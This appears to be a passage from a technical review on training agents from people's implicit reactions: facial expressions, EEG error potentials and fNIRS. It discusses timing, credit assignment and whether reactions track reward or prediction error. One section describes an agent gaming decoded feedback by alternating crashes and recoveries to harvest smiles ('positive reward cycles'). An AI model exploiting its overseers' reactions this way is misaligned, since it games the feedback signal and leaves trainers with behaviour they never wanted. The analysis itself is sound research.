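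Knox and Stone's Tetris agent made less than one move per second, so trainers could respond to individual moves and the agent didn't need this rule. They used it for Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely and that nobody could respond in less than 0.2 seconds. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 0.25 of the credit, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

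The same idea works for a frown that follows a few separate events. If the frown comes at time t and the events happened at times tᵢ, the credit for event i is

cᵢ = f(t − tᵢ) / Σⱼ f(t − tⱼ)

In an invented example, events happen at 0 and 2 seconds and the person frowns at 3.4 seconds, so the lags are 3.4 and 1.4 seconds. If the density is 0.1 at 3.4 seconds and 0.5 at 1.4 seconds, the later event gets 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5), or five sixths of the credit, and the earlier one gets one sixth.

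This calculation assumes that one of the two events caused the frown and that, apart from the timing, both were equally likely to have done so. If people also often frown for unrelated reasons, and this adds 0.2 to the denominator, the later event gets 0.625 of the credit, the earlier one gets 0.125, and the remaining 0.25 goes to neither. Or suppose that the earlier event was a crash, and that crashes draw a frown five times as often as events like the later one. The two events then share the credit equally, because 5 × 0.1 equals 1 × 0.5. A robot will rarely know how often each kind of event draws a frown, because how people react to different events is part of what it is trying to learn.

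An algorithm can use the credits in two ways, which the 2021 survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* calls "aggregate" and "individual" reward. With aggregate reward, the algorithm multiplies the feedback by each event's credit. If the frown counts as −1, the later event gets the label −5/6 and the earlier one −1/6. If more feedback arrives, the algorithm adds up the shares for each event, as Li and colleagues describe for TAMER.

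With individual reward, the algorithm keeps the frown whole and compares it with a weighted sum of its own predictions:

error = −1 − (1/6 × Ĥ₁ + 5/6 × Ĥ₂)

Ĥ₁ and Ĥ₂ are the model's predicted feedback for the earlier and later events. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agent used this form. Its advantage is that what the model has already learned can account for the frown. If the model already predicts 0 for the earlier event and −1.2 for the later one, the weighted sum is −1 and the error is 0, so the frown does not lower the prediction for the earlier event. Aggregate reward would label the earlier event −1/6 regardless of what the model had learned about it.

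### Choosing the density

According to the survey, few people have studied which density is best, and nobody has established an answer. Many systems use a uniform density like the one for Mountain Car. Knox and Stone's other example is a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which rises quickly and tails off slowly. They supported their timing assumptions with measurements of how quickly people respond in visual search experiments. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) uses the same gamma distribution for spoken feedback, although speaking and pressing a key may take different amounts of time.

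The exact length of the credit window may not matter much for deliberate feedback. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds feedback to imitation learning, compares windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on one task. The average success rates were 0.69, 0.71 and 0.76, but with standard deviations above 0.4 and only five training runs per window, there is too little data to show that the longest window was better.

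The choice of density matters more for faces. If a typical frown begins 1.47 seconds after its cause, the uniform density from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds gives the true cause no credit, and only a few per cent of the gamma distribution lies beyond that point. An agent that used either density for frowns would usually attribute the frown to an action that came too late to have caused it. Both densities also exclude reactions that anticipate an event. To allow for these, the designer would have to give some probability to negative lags, and the agent would have to wait briefly after each frown to see what follows.

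### Late, missing and discontinued feedback

Arakawa and colleagues use a cruder rule in DQN-TAMER. When feedback f arrives, the algorithm applies it in full to every recent pair of state and action, and trains its model of the person to reduce

L(Ĥ) = Σ (Ĥ(s, a) − f)²

where the sum covers all those pairs. They tested this with simulated observers, who judged whether each move in an 8 by 8 maze brought the agent closer to the goal. The feedback came immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The algorithm was not given these numbers and assumed a probability of 1/3 for each.

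Every piece of feedback therefore reached the right action, but also up to two others that the observer was not judging. These errors partly cancel over many repetitions, because the same action sometimes occurs next to good moves and sometimes bad ones.

Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN-TAMER with simply adding the feedback to the reward from the maze. The simple method learned faster than an agent without a human observer when the feedback was immediate, but not when it was delayed. With delayed feedback, DQN-TAMER still did better than the other methods, even though its assumed probabilities for the delays were wrong. But those probabilities covered exactly the three delays that could occur, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if reactions regularly arrived outside the expected window.

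People also don't react to every event. Arakawa and colleagues gave their simulated observers a fixed probability of responding at each step, and all the algorithms learned more slowly when this probability was low. DQN-TAMER adds examples to its model of the person only when feedback arrives, so it doesn't count silence as a neutral judgment. Knox and Stone made the same choice because a silent trainer may be distracted or may have stopped training.

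To cope with long silences, DQN-TAMER trains a separate network, Q̂, on the reward from the environment. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

DQN-TAMER's weight on human feedback, α_h, starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. When the observers left after 30 episodes, DQN-TAMER kept improving. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that learns only from people, seems to have stopped improving.

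A robot that has to learn entirely from reactions can't use this safeguard, because it has no other reward to fall back on. The absence of feedback is also harder to recognise in a face than on a keyboard. The camera still records a blank expression, which may mean that the observer is satisfied, bored or looking at something else.

### Eligibility traces

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for feedback that depends on the agent's current policy, doesn't use a density. It keeps a running record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace. At each step it updates the trace e and then the parameters θ of the policy:

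e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s), for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + αfe

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely. The reaction delay d is fixed, f is the feedback, α is the learning rate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old actions fade from the trace.

If λ is 0.5, the action from d steps ago has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.5, and the one before that 0.25. Positive feedback makes all of them more likely in these proportions, and negative feedback makes them less likely. The agent doesn't have to store a list of past actions or calculate any integrals.

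The trace is less flexible than a density because its weights always decline with age once the fixed delay has passed, whereas a density can give the most credit to actions in the middle of the range. The trace's weights also don't add up to 1. Over a long history, their sum approaches 1 / (1 − λ), which is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9. A high λ therefore increases the total effect of each piece of feedback as well as spreading it further back. This can be useful if the person is reacting to a whole manoeuvre, but it gives other steps a lot of undeserved credit if the person is reacting to only one.

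### The timing of brain signals

EEG responses to errors are much faster than facial reactions, and their timing is more regular. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2024), in *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*, describe the typical response to a machine's error as four voltage peaks, positive at about 200 milliseconds, negative at 250, positive at 320 and negative at 450. Researchers cut the recording into short stretches called epochs, each aligned with the onset of an event, so that the same part of the response appears in the same place in every epoch.

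The alignment between a reaction and the event that caused it is never perfect. When Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues simulated EEG data to train a decoder, they shifted the whole response up to 100 milliseconds earlier or later to imitate real variation.

Epochs also require an event with a clear onset, which laboratory tasks provide. In *Latency correction of error-related potentials reduces BCI calibration time*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues asked people to watch a device move towards a target in separate steps, 1.7 to 4 seconds apart. Their decoder used the EEG from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after each step. No two steps could fall within the same window, so the design of the experiment removed the problem of working out which step caused a reaction.

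A robot arm that moves smoothly has no such steps, and people may notice at different times that it is reaching for the wrong object. Decoders can still detect reactions without a known onset. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues cite a study of 15 people by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, in which decoders trained for each person had a true-positive rate of 70.0% and a true-negative rate of 86.8%.

The blood response that fNIRS measures is slow, which makes it hard to match to the event that caused it. Santaniello and colleagues divided their recordings into overlapping windows, generally 5 to 7 seconds long, with a new window starting every 1 to 2 seconds. They summarised each signal in a window with six numbers, including its average and slope, and labelled the window according to how the agent was performing at the end of it.

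This label is often wrong just after a change. If the agent starts to fail one second before a window ends, the window gets the failure label, but the blood signal lags by 5 to 7 seconds and still mostly reflects the earlier good behaviour. The method can work because an agent that started failing in this experiment kept failing until the end of the episode, so most later windows had the right label. For the same reason, the decoder can recognise a period of bad performance but would have trouble picking out one mistake among several good actions. EEG can easily separate two errors that are two seconds apart, but their blood responses would overlap almost completely.

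Overlapping windows can also cause time-aliasing. When a six-second window moves forward by one second, five sixths of its content stays the same. The overlap causes few problems while the agent's performance is steady, because neighbouring windows then have the same label.

### When the delay changes with the task

A decoder that has learned when reactions occur in one task may search for them at the wrong time in another. According to *Latency Correction of Event-Related Potentials Between Different Experimental Protocols*, the experimental protocol can affect both the size and timing of EEG responses, which usually prevents decoders from generalising between protocols.

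Iturrate and colleagues measured how the timing of the response to errors changed across three tasks. Participants watched a cursor move left or right, then a simulated robot arm move in two dimensions, and finally a real robot arm. About 30% of the movements went in the wrong direction. The response shifted by about 60 milliseconds between the cursor and the simulated arm, and by about 41 milliseconds between the simulated and real arms.

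A delay of 60 milliseconds is enough to make a decoder misclassify a response. The typical response has a negative peak at 250 milliseconds and a positive peak at 320. If the whole response is 60 milliseconds late, the negative peak comes at 310 milliseconds, only 10 milliseconds before the positive peak normally occurs.

Their correction has three steps:

1. For each task, average the responses to errors and to correct movements, and subtract one average from the other.
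2. Slide the resulting curve for the old task along the curve for the new task to find the shift d at which they match best, d = argmax over τ of Σₜ x(t) y(t + τ), where x is the old curve and y the new one.
3. Move all the old recordings by d and use them, together with the few recordings available from the new task, to train a decoder.

Six of the twelve participants calibrated a decoder from scratch for each task, and the other six reused corrected recordings from the previous task. Calibration continued until the decoder reached 75% cross-validation accuracy, and each decoder was then tested on 400 new movements. People who reused recordings needed about half as many calibration trials for the simulated arm, with a similar reduction for the real arm. Accuracy on the new movements did not differ significantly between the two groups.

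The saving is large, but with six people in each group, a moderate loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The method also shifts the whole response by a single amount, which Iturrate and colleagues estimated from one electrode. A single shift can't correct a response that stretches or whose peaks move by different amounts. The researchers suggest methods that can stretch the signal as a next step.

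A single shift also does not remove variation from trial to trial. Li, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the influence of latency variability on EEG classifiers*, distinguish shifts between conditions from jitter, the variation within one condition. Jitter blurs the average response and makes it look weaker than the individual responses. To remove jitter, they shift each trial to match a template. They then align the conditions, and finally the participants. But they build a separate template for each condition, so they must already know which condition a trial belongs to. This is acceptable for analysing a finished experiment, but a decoder working on a new task could not make the correction this way, because the condition is what it has to predict.

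The method of Iturrate and colleagues has a milder form of the same limitation. To compute the curve for the new task, they need some movements labeled as errors and others labeled as correct, but nobody has these labels when the reward is unknown. A designer could stage a few obvious mistakes in the new task and measure the delay from those, provided that people react to staged mistakes as quickly as to real ones.

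The delay can also change while a person does the same task. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, a negative component of the error response came earlier as the experiment went on. Its size did not change, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The most plausible one is that people got used to the task. A delay correction made at the start of a session might therefore be slightly wrong by the end.

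The timing problem is larger for faces. When Cui and colleagues moved their decoder from Robotaxi to the robot arm, they suspected that people would react to whole actions, such as picking up an object and placing it in the bin, rather than to the motor commands the arm received every 25 milliseconds. The window from Robotaxi was too short to cover whole actions, so they averaged the decoder's scores over each whole trajectory instead of estimating a new delay. Each trajectory contained at most one event with a nonzero reward, so they could score it without matching each expression to a moment.

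## Whether reactions follow reward, value or surprise

Even when a decoder links a frown to the right event, the frown may not measure that event's reward. Suppose the bus in Robotaxi hits a roadblock and costs the observer $1. The observer may frown because of the loss or because the bus missed a passenger waiting one square away. An observer who expected the bus to hit a parked car may look relieved. EMPATHIC gives all of these reactions the label −1.

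### The rival quantities

The reward r rates one step. The value V(s) of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy π. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

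V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

E stands for the average over the possible next states s′.

A prediction error is the difference between what happened and what someone expected, with its sign:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

For a human observer, V is their own estimate, which may be wrong. Surprise is |δ|, the size of the prediction error. *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* links δ to an outcome's value and |δ| to its salience, or how much it stands out, whether it is good or bad.

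In a simplified example, the bus is one square away from both a passenger and a parked car, and anything that happens afterwards is ignored. An optimistic observer gives the bus a 90% chance of picking up the passenger and a 10% chance of hitting the car, and so expects a reward of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4.9. A pessimistic observer reverses the odds and expects −3.9. The table also includes a roadblock, which neither observer had thought of.

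| Event | Reward | Prediction error for the optimist | Prediction error for the pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | +6 | +1.1 | +9.9 |
| Roadblock | −1 | −5.9 | +2.9 |
| Parked car | −5 | −9.9 | −1.1 |

The passenger is worth the same to both observers, but the optimist largely expected one. The roadblock loses both of them money, yet the pessimist may look relieved. Ranking the events by surprise gives another order, with the crash first for the optimist and the passenger first for the pessimist.

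If the objects are further away, turning left leads to the passenger in a few steps and turning right leads to the car. The turn itself has a reward of 0. Without discounting, the action value is 6 for turning left and −5 for turning right. If the bus turns left 90% of the time, V is 4.9 and turning left has an advantage of +1.1. After the turn, an observer who sees where the bus is heading expects a reward of 6, so the prediction error at the pickup is 0. Someone who reacts to prediction errors will therefore smile at the turn, not at the pickup, when the reward arrives.

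The prediction error at this turn equals the advantage, but chance can make the two differ. If a new passenger happens to appear right in front of the bus, the observer's prediction error rises even though the bus did nothing to cause it.

### The other statistics that Cui and colleagues tried

Cui and colleagues also tried to decode six other task statistics from the Robotaxi recordings, but all six decoders overfitted. Four of the statistics were the action value and the advantage, each calculated for the best possible policy and for the policy the bus was following. The other two were optimality, which is 1 if an action has the highest value available and 0 otherwise, and a quantity they called surprise.

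Cui and colleagues define "surprise" as the action value under the bus's own policy minus the action value under the best policy, which measures how much return the bus will lose by continuing to follow its own policy. Unlike the surprise defined above, this quantity does not depend on the observer's expectations, so they did not test a prediction error in the ordinary sense.

The six failures also don't show that faces follow reward instead. The reward decoder only had to handle the moments when the bus reached an object, while the others had to label every time step, where time-aliasing makes learning harder. A fair comparison would train a reward decoder on every step too, or train a prediction-error decoder on the same events as the reward decoder.

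Even that might not separate reward from prediction error in this game. An observer who considers all three objects equally likely expects a reward of (6 − 1 − 5) / 3 = 0, so every prediction error equals the reward. With other expectations the two differ, but the passenger's +6 is the highest possible reward and the parked car's −5 is the lowest, so the prediction error is never negative for a passenger or positive for a parked car. Only the roadblock's prediction error can have either sign. A decoder that responded only to prediction errors would still tend to rank passengers above parked cars, and Cui and colleagues would have counted this as success in ranking rewards.

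The recordings could settle part of the question. If facial expressions follow prediction errors, observers should look unhappier about a roadblock when the bus was heading for a passenger than when it was heading for a parked car. The bus's destination should make no difference if expressions follow reward.

The observers' smiles were not strongly related to gains or losses, but they might still reflect something else, such as how striking an event was.

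### Evidence from facial muscles

Psychologists have measured reactions to wins and losses more directly with facial electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. They usually record from the corrugator, which draws the brows together in a frown, and the zygomaticus, which pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile.

Wu and Clark (2014), in *Disappointment and regret enhance corrugator reactivity in a gambling task*, had 51 people play 112 rounds of a game for real money. In each round, the player chose between two wheels. Each wheel had two possible outcomes, which could be wins or losses of 70 or 210 pence. The player saw the chosen wheel's result for four seconds and, after a blank screen, saw the other wheel's result as well, then rated how pleasant the outcome was from 1 to 9.

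The frown muscle became more active as the outcome got worse. The fitted slope was 0.009% of baseline activity per penny, or about 4 percentage points between the largest win and the largest loss. The effect was reliable (p < 0.01) but small compared with that on the ratings, which differed by about 5.5 points on the nine-point scale over the same range. The smile muscle's activity did not vary with the outcome, but it did increase in response to pleasant photographs later in the same session, so faulty electrodes are an unlikely explanation.

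Players also reacted to the result of the wheel they had rejected. A player who had just lost 70 pence frowned more on learning that the other wheel would have won 210. In the fitted model, the missed outcome had about as much effect on the frown as the actual outcome, in the opposite direction. Reward is a poor explanation for this, because the player's winnings didn't change when the second result appeared. A prediction error about those winnings would also be zero at that point. The frown seems to follow a comparison between the chosen option and the alternative, which makes it more like an advantage calculated in hindsight. Someone watching a robot might similarly frown at an acceptable action because a better one was available.

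Wu and Clark found no effect of how probable an outcome was. This is evidence against reactions following surprise, since an improbable outcome is surprising whether it is good or bad. It is weaker evidence against their following signed prediction errors. If a wheel pays x with probability p and y otherwise, the prediction error after x is (1 − p)(x − y). If reactions followed this error, players would frown most after unlikely losses and least after unlikely wins, and these effects would cancel in an analysis that averages over wins and losses. Wu and Clark found no significant interactions either, but the main effect of the outcome was so small that they could easily have missed a subtler interaction.

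In another gambling game, by contrast, smile-muscle activity rose after losses as well as wins. Wu, van Dijk and Clark (2014), in *Near-wins and near-losses in gambling*, recorded 45 people, recruited partly for their interest in gambling, as they watched a wheel of fortune with eight segments. Wins and losses each came up on one spin in eight, and the other spins paid nothing. Smile-muscle activity rose by 7.55% after wins, 12.34% after losses and 1.79% after spins that paid nothing, but the difference between wins and losses was not significant. The frown muscle responded only to losses.

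A decoder that treated smile-muscle activity as positive reward would have scored the losses at least as highly as the wins. Both were rare, so the players may have been reacting to surprise. But the smile muscle also became more active after near-wins, when the wheel stopped one segment away from the win, and these were as common as complete misses. Near-wins also paid nothing and made people feel less lucky. Excitement might explain all three reactions better than reward or rarity. The players may also have been responding partly to sounds, because the wheel played applause after wins and booing after losses.

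Other experiments have produced clearer smiles. In *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns*, people played a game and learned the results from an android's facial expressions. They smiled more when they won, and their brows relaxed less when they lost. Smiling may depend on having someone to smile at, and Cui and colleagues' observers sat alone in an isolated room. Smiles were not very informative in Robotaxi, but they might be more informative with a robot that has a face.

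The frown is not dependable either. In *Escalating frustration*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 32 people to complete a €2 coin by pressing buttons to show which way arrows pointed. The program was set in advance to block 140 of the 210 attempts, telling people they had been too slow even when they had not. Neither frown-muscle activity (p = 0.15) nor smile-muscle activity (p = 0.84) differed reliably between wins and blocked attempts.

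Eben and colleagues think their sample may have been too small, since they chose its size to detect differences in behaviour. They also pooled all the blocked attempts to get enough data, although participants said they were more frustrated when the program blocked them close to the reward. The reward was always zero after a block, but the expected return varied beforehand. The program let people through after about five in seven correct responses. If the chance was the same every time, an attempt with one response left was worth 5/7 × €2, or about €1.43, and an attempt with four left was worth about €0.52. A block at the last step therefore took away almost three times as much as a block with four responses left.

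The frustration ratings fit a prediction error much better than they fit reward, but not completely. People also reported more frustration after putting in more work, even when they had been equally close to the coin, and none of the quantities defined above includes past effort. They gave these ratings at the end of the session while looking at pictures of the different situations, so the ratings may partly reflect how people think frustration ought to work.

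Faces can also change before any reward arrives. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* describes an experiment in which people worked for food or gentle touch. The more they wanted a reward, the more their frown muscle relaxed while they waited for it and, for food, the more active their smile muscle became. This would be expected if faces follow value. After the food came, the frown muscle relaxed again for the foods people liked best. The same face can apparently respond to expected return at one moment and to reward a few seconds later.

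### Whether error-related potentials mark errors

*A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* defines error-related potentials (ErrPs) as responses to "perceived wrongdoing or unexpected events". An unexpected event is not necessarily an error, so a decoder cannot simply treat an ErrP as a label for a bad action. In most of the experiments on observed errors that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list, errors made up between 9% and 40% of events, so they were also the less common outcome. Researchers usually obtain the ErrP by subtracting the average response to correct events from the average response to errors, so the result also includes the effects of any other difference between the two kinds of event, such as rarity.

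An experiment can separate errors from surprises if the observer knows something the player does not. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, describe an earlier experiment from their group that used a shell game. Observers watched a player follow a ball hidden under one of two moving shells and then point to a shell. In some rounds the ball switched shells, and only the observers could see this. In those rounds the observers expected the player to be wrong, and their brain response was larger when the player was right.

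This seems to favour surprise, but the observer may instead be reacting, on the player's behalf, to a mistake. In the rounds with a switch, a player who points to the correct shell has lost track of the ball, which is a mistake from the player's own point of view.

Albrecht and Bellebaum tested the two explanations by making some rounds more than three times as fast. Fast rounds make the player's choice harder to predict without changing which choice is a mistake. They predicted that the response between 250 and 420 milliseconds would follow the observers' expectations, but in the 33 observers they analysed, it did not. It was larger for errors than for correct choices, but only in the fast rounds. An earlier response, at about 160 milliseconds, was larger for choices that the observers considered less likely (p = 0.034). This effect was small, and Albrecht and Bellebaum had not planned to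 examine it.

Another approach is to make errors common. In *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures* (Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni, 2018), 25 people watched a virtual arm, seen as if it were their own, reach for a glass. The arm missed more often than it succeeded, but the misses still produced the usual brain responses to errors. *EEG indices of performance monitoring activity and error predictability* (2017), a shorter report of the same design with 20 people, gives the error rate as 70% and describes stronger theta waves after errors.

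These experiments are good evidence that an error doesn't have to be rare to produce the response, but weaker evidence that it doesn't have to be unexpected. People have a lifetime's experience of hands reaching the glass they aim for, and an hour of misses may not change what they expect. Pezzetta and colleagues also found a stronger drop in alpha waves after the rarer correct actions, which they interpret as a response to novelty. A decoder might therefore be able to distinguish errors from rare events by using different frequencies.

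Much more research has been done on people who receive feedback on their own choices. It focuses on the feedback-related negativity, a dip in voltage about a quarter of a second after the feedback. The dip is closely related to the ErrP, but people in these experiments are playing rather than watching. According to *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, researchers commonly interpret the dip as a signed prediction error because it grows as outcomes become worse than expected.

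Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, found that the dip was larger when people missed a reward than when they received one, as expected, but also larger when they escaped a loss than when they suffered one. They conclude that the dip shows whether people got less of something than they expected, regardless of whether they wanted it. A decoder trained only on missed rewards could therefore mistake a lucky escape for a failure. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, studied the same dispute using money and painful shocks. They also favour an account in which the response follows violated expectations, good or bad.

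More recent work supports the signed account, at least for positive feedback. In *Prediction-error-dependent processing of immediate and delayed positive feedback*, Weber and Bellebaum (2024) found that the response depended on the prediction error for positive feedback but not for negative feedback. In *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, the response to positive feedback shrank as people learned, and a similar response appeared at the cue that predicted the feedback, like the shift from the pickup to the turn in the taxi example. The response to negative feedback stayed fairly stable.

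If this asymmetry also holds for observers, brain signals could indicate a robot's mistakes more reliably than its successes. But because the results conflict, it is risky to assume that an ErrP means the same thing in every setting. Suppose a decoder learns from people's reactions to a machine that errs 20% of the time, and the signal it relies on reflects surprise. When people then watch an inexperienced machine that errs 80% of the time, its successes will surprise them, and the decoder will label those successes as errors.

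### Feedback that depends on the agent's policy

The clearest demonstration that people judge an action against what came before uses explicit feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the quickest route that avoided some green squares. After every step, the trainers moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise and treats).

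In the first two episodes, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a long detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode every dog took the detour, so all the trainers judged the same first step from the same square, and only the dog's history differed. The average feedback was +9.8 for the previously bad dog, −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good dog.

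A fixed reward for the step cannot explain why the score changed sign. An advantage can explain it, because the detour is an improvement for a dog that used to trample the green squares and a step backwards for one that used to take the shortest route. The fit is imperfect, though. The alright dog had already been taking the detour, so its advantage was about zero, yet it received the lowest average score of the three, although the difference from the good dog was not significant. The trainers may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with the ideal route as well as with its past behaviour.

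Advantage also explains why praise fades. In the taxi example, if the bus turns left towards the passenger with probability p, the advantage of turning left is 6 − [6p − 5(1 − p)] = 11(1 − p). It falls from 9.9 when p is 0.1 to 1.1 when p is 0.9, and to 0 when the bus always turns left. Fatigue may explain why trainers in earlier TAMER studies gave less and less feedback, but they may also have had less to comment on.

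TAMER treats a reward as an estimate of how good an action is, and MacGlashan and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They used many quick rewards to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for staying, it drove off. TAMER had treated that reward as a new, lower estimate of how good it was to stay, which fell below its estimate for driving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The comparison comes from one trainer, who was also a co-author, but the fault comes from how TAMER learns rather than from the trainer's skill.

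Observers' facial expressions could unintentionally cause the same problem. If people smile broadly the first time a robot sorts a can and only faintly the fiftieth time, a decoder that treats the size of the smile as reward will output a lower reward for the fiftieth can, as if sorting cans had become less worthwhile.

### What happens if the agent treats a prediction error as reward

Suppose that an observer's expectation m moves a fraction η of the way towards each new reward:

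δ = r − m

m ← m + ηδ

Suppose also that the decoder recovers δ perfectly and the agent uses it as its reward. If η is 0.1, the observer starts by expecting 0, and the bus picks up nothing but passengers, then the first passenger earns 6, the tenth about 2.3 and the twentieth about 0.8. Since each δ equals the change in m divided by η, all the decoded rewards together add up to

Σδ = (m at the end − m at the start) / η

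The total decoded reward depends only on how far the observer's expectation has moved. A bus that always picks up passengers and a bus that always hits parked cars both earn no reward per event once the observer is used to them. An agent that maximizes its average decoded reward therefore has no long-run incentive to drive well rather than badly.

An agent could even gain reward by alternating between failure and recovery, if the decoder detects smiles more easily than frowns. After a run of crashes has lowered the observer's expectation to −5, the next passenger brings +11. Under the equations above, the disappointments during the crashes cancel the delights during the recovery. But a decoder that picks up less of the disappointment would give the agent a net gain from each cycle. MacGlashan and colleagues note that algorithms which treat human feedback as reward have often fallen into "positive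 reward cycles", which lead to behaviour the trainer never wanted.

The remedy is to use the decoded number differently. In an actor-critic algorithm, one component, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, calculates a prediction error that tells the actor how to change. COACH puts the person in the critic's place, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* explains. Without a delay or a trace, COACH changes the policy's parameters by αf ∇ log π(a | s), where f is the person's feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this increases the return as long as f equals Q(s, a) on average, minus any baseline v(s) that does not depend on the action. The baseline drops out because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1:

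Σₐ π(a | s) v(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = v(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

Fading praise then does no harm, because feedback of 0 leaves the policy unchanged. The observer also does not need an accurate idea of the agent's policy. If they have not noticed that the robot has improved, their baseline is outdated, but it still cancels out, as an accurate one would.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* proves that COACH converges under advantage feedback when it uses an eligibility trace, which also applies later feedback to earlier actions. The proof uses the fact that the advantages of all future actions average zero, so the extra feedback adds noise but no bias.

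All of this requires people to react to long-term consequences. If an observer reacts only to the immediate reward, f will be 0 at the turn towards the passenger, and without a trace the bus won't learn to make that turn. An agent will unlearn good behaviour if its designer uses reactions as reward when they are advantages, and it may be unable to plan ahead if the designer uses them as advantages when they are reward.

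The size of the reaction also matters. The pessimist in the taxi example has a prediction error of +9.9 after a passenger and +2.9 after a roadblock. COACH would reinforce both but favour the passenger. A decoder that outputs only "good" or "bad" would score both events equally, and the bus would learn to hit roadblocks as readily as it picks up passengers. This mistake goes away if the observer notices the bus improving, because a roadblock disappoints an observer who expects anything better than −1.

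### How stable an observer's expectations are

Defenders of reward decoding can reply that expectations change little in a short, well-designed experiment. If the observer's baseline is a constant b, the prediction error is r − b, which ranks events in the same order as the reward r. Adding b to the decoded prediction error then recovers the reward.

Several features of Robotaxi help keep the baseline steady. The observers had already practised, and they watched only three episodes of a bus that did not learn. A passenger was worth $6 to the observer whether or not it was expected, so even a fully expected pickup gave the observer some reason to pay attention. Cui and colleagues also note that the bus's actions had no large long-term effect on the return, which keeps reward and value closer than they would be in a task that requires planning.

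This reply is reasonable for expectations about the driver in general, but it works less well for moment-to-moment expectations, which Cui and colleagues deliberately violated by making the bus change its plans. An observer who has watched the bus drive straight at a passenger for five steps has a different baseline from one who has watched it drive at a parked car.

The reply also applies only to training. A decoder is meant to help an agent improve, and people's expectations change as the agent improves, just as their reactions change when a robot keeps repeating an error. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out changing expectations and suggest modelling them explicitly. A robot could keep a running estimate of the reward the observer expects, m, and add it to each decoded reaction, δ, to recover the reward, r = δ + m. It would have to guess the starting value of m and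 how quickly m changes, and neither is likely to be the same for someone who has owned the robot for a year as for a student who has watched a bus for three episodes.

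## Turning decoded reactions into better behaviour

Suppose a decoder outputs a 70% probability that a robot has just made a mistake. The robot still needs a rule for using that number, and the rule determines how much harm a decoding error can do. Among other options, the robot can treat the number as evidence about the person's reward function, add it to the task's own rewards, or use it to correct its estimate of the action's value. Knox and Stone's *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals* tested eight ways of combining learned human feedback with a task's own reward, and obtained better final performance than from either source alone.

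### Updating a belief about the reward

The agent in Robotaxi can tell the three kinds of object apart, but it does not know which is worth +6, which −1 and which −5. There are six possible rankings. In the method that Cui and colleagues use, the agent keeps a probability for each ranking and updates it every time the bus reaches an object:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here m is a ranking, q is the event, x is the recorded reaction and P(m) is the agent's belief before the event. For P(q | x, m), the agent uses the decoder's probability for the reward m assigns to the object. If the decoder gives +6 a probability of 0.5 after the bus reaches object A, the agent multiplies its belief in every ranking where A is worth +6 by 0.5. It then rescales the six beliefs so they add up to 1.

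In an invented example, the bus reaches objects A, B and C once each. The decoder's probabilities for +6, −1 and −5 are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for A, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for B and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for C. The agent starts with equal probability on all six rankings.

| A | B | C | Product of the probabilities | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.080 | 34% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.060 | 25% |
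| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036 | 15% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024 | 10% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.024 | 10% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012 | 5% |

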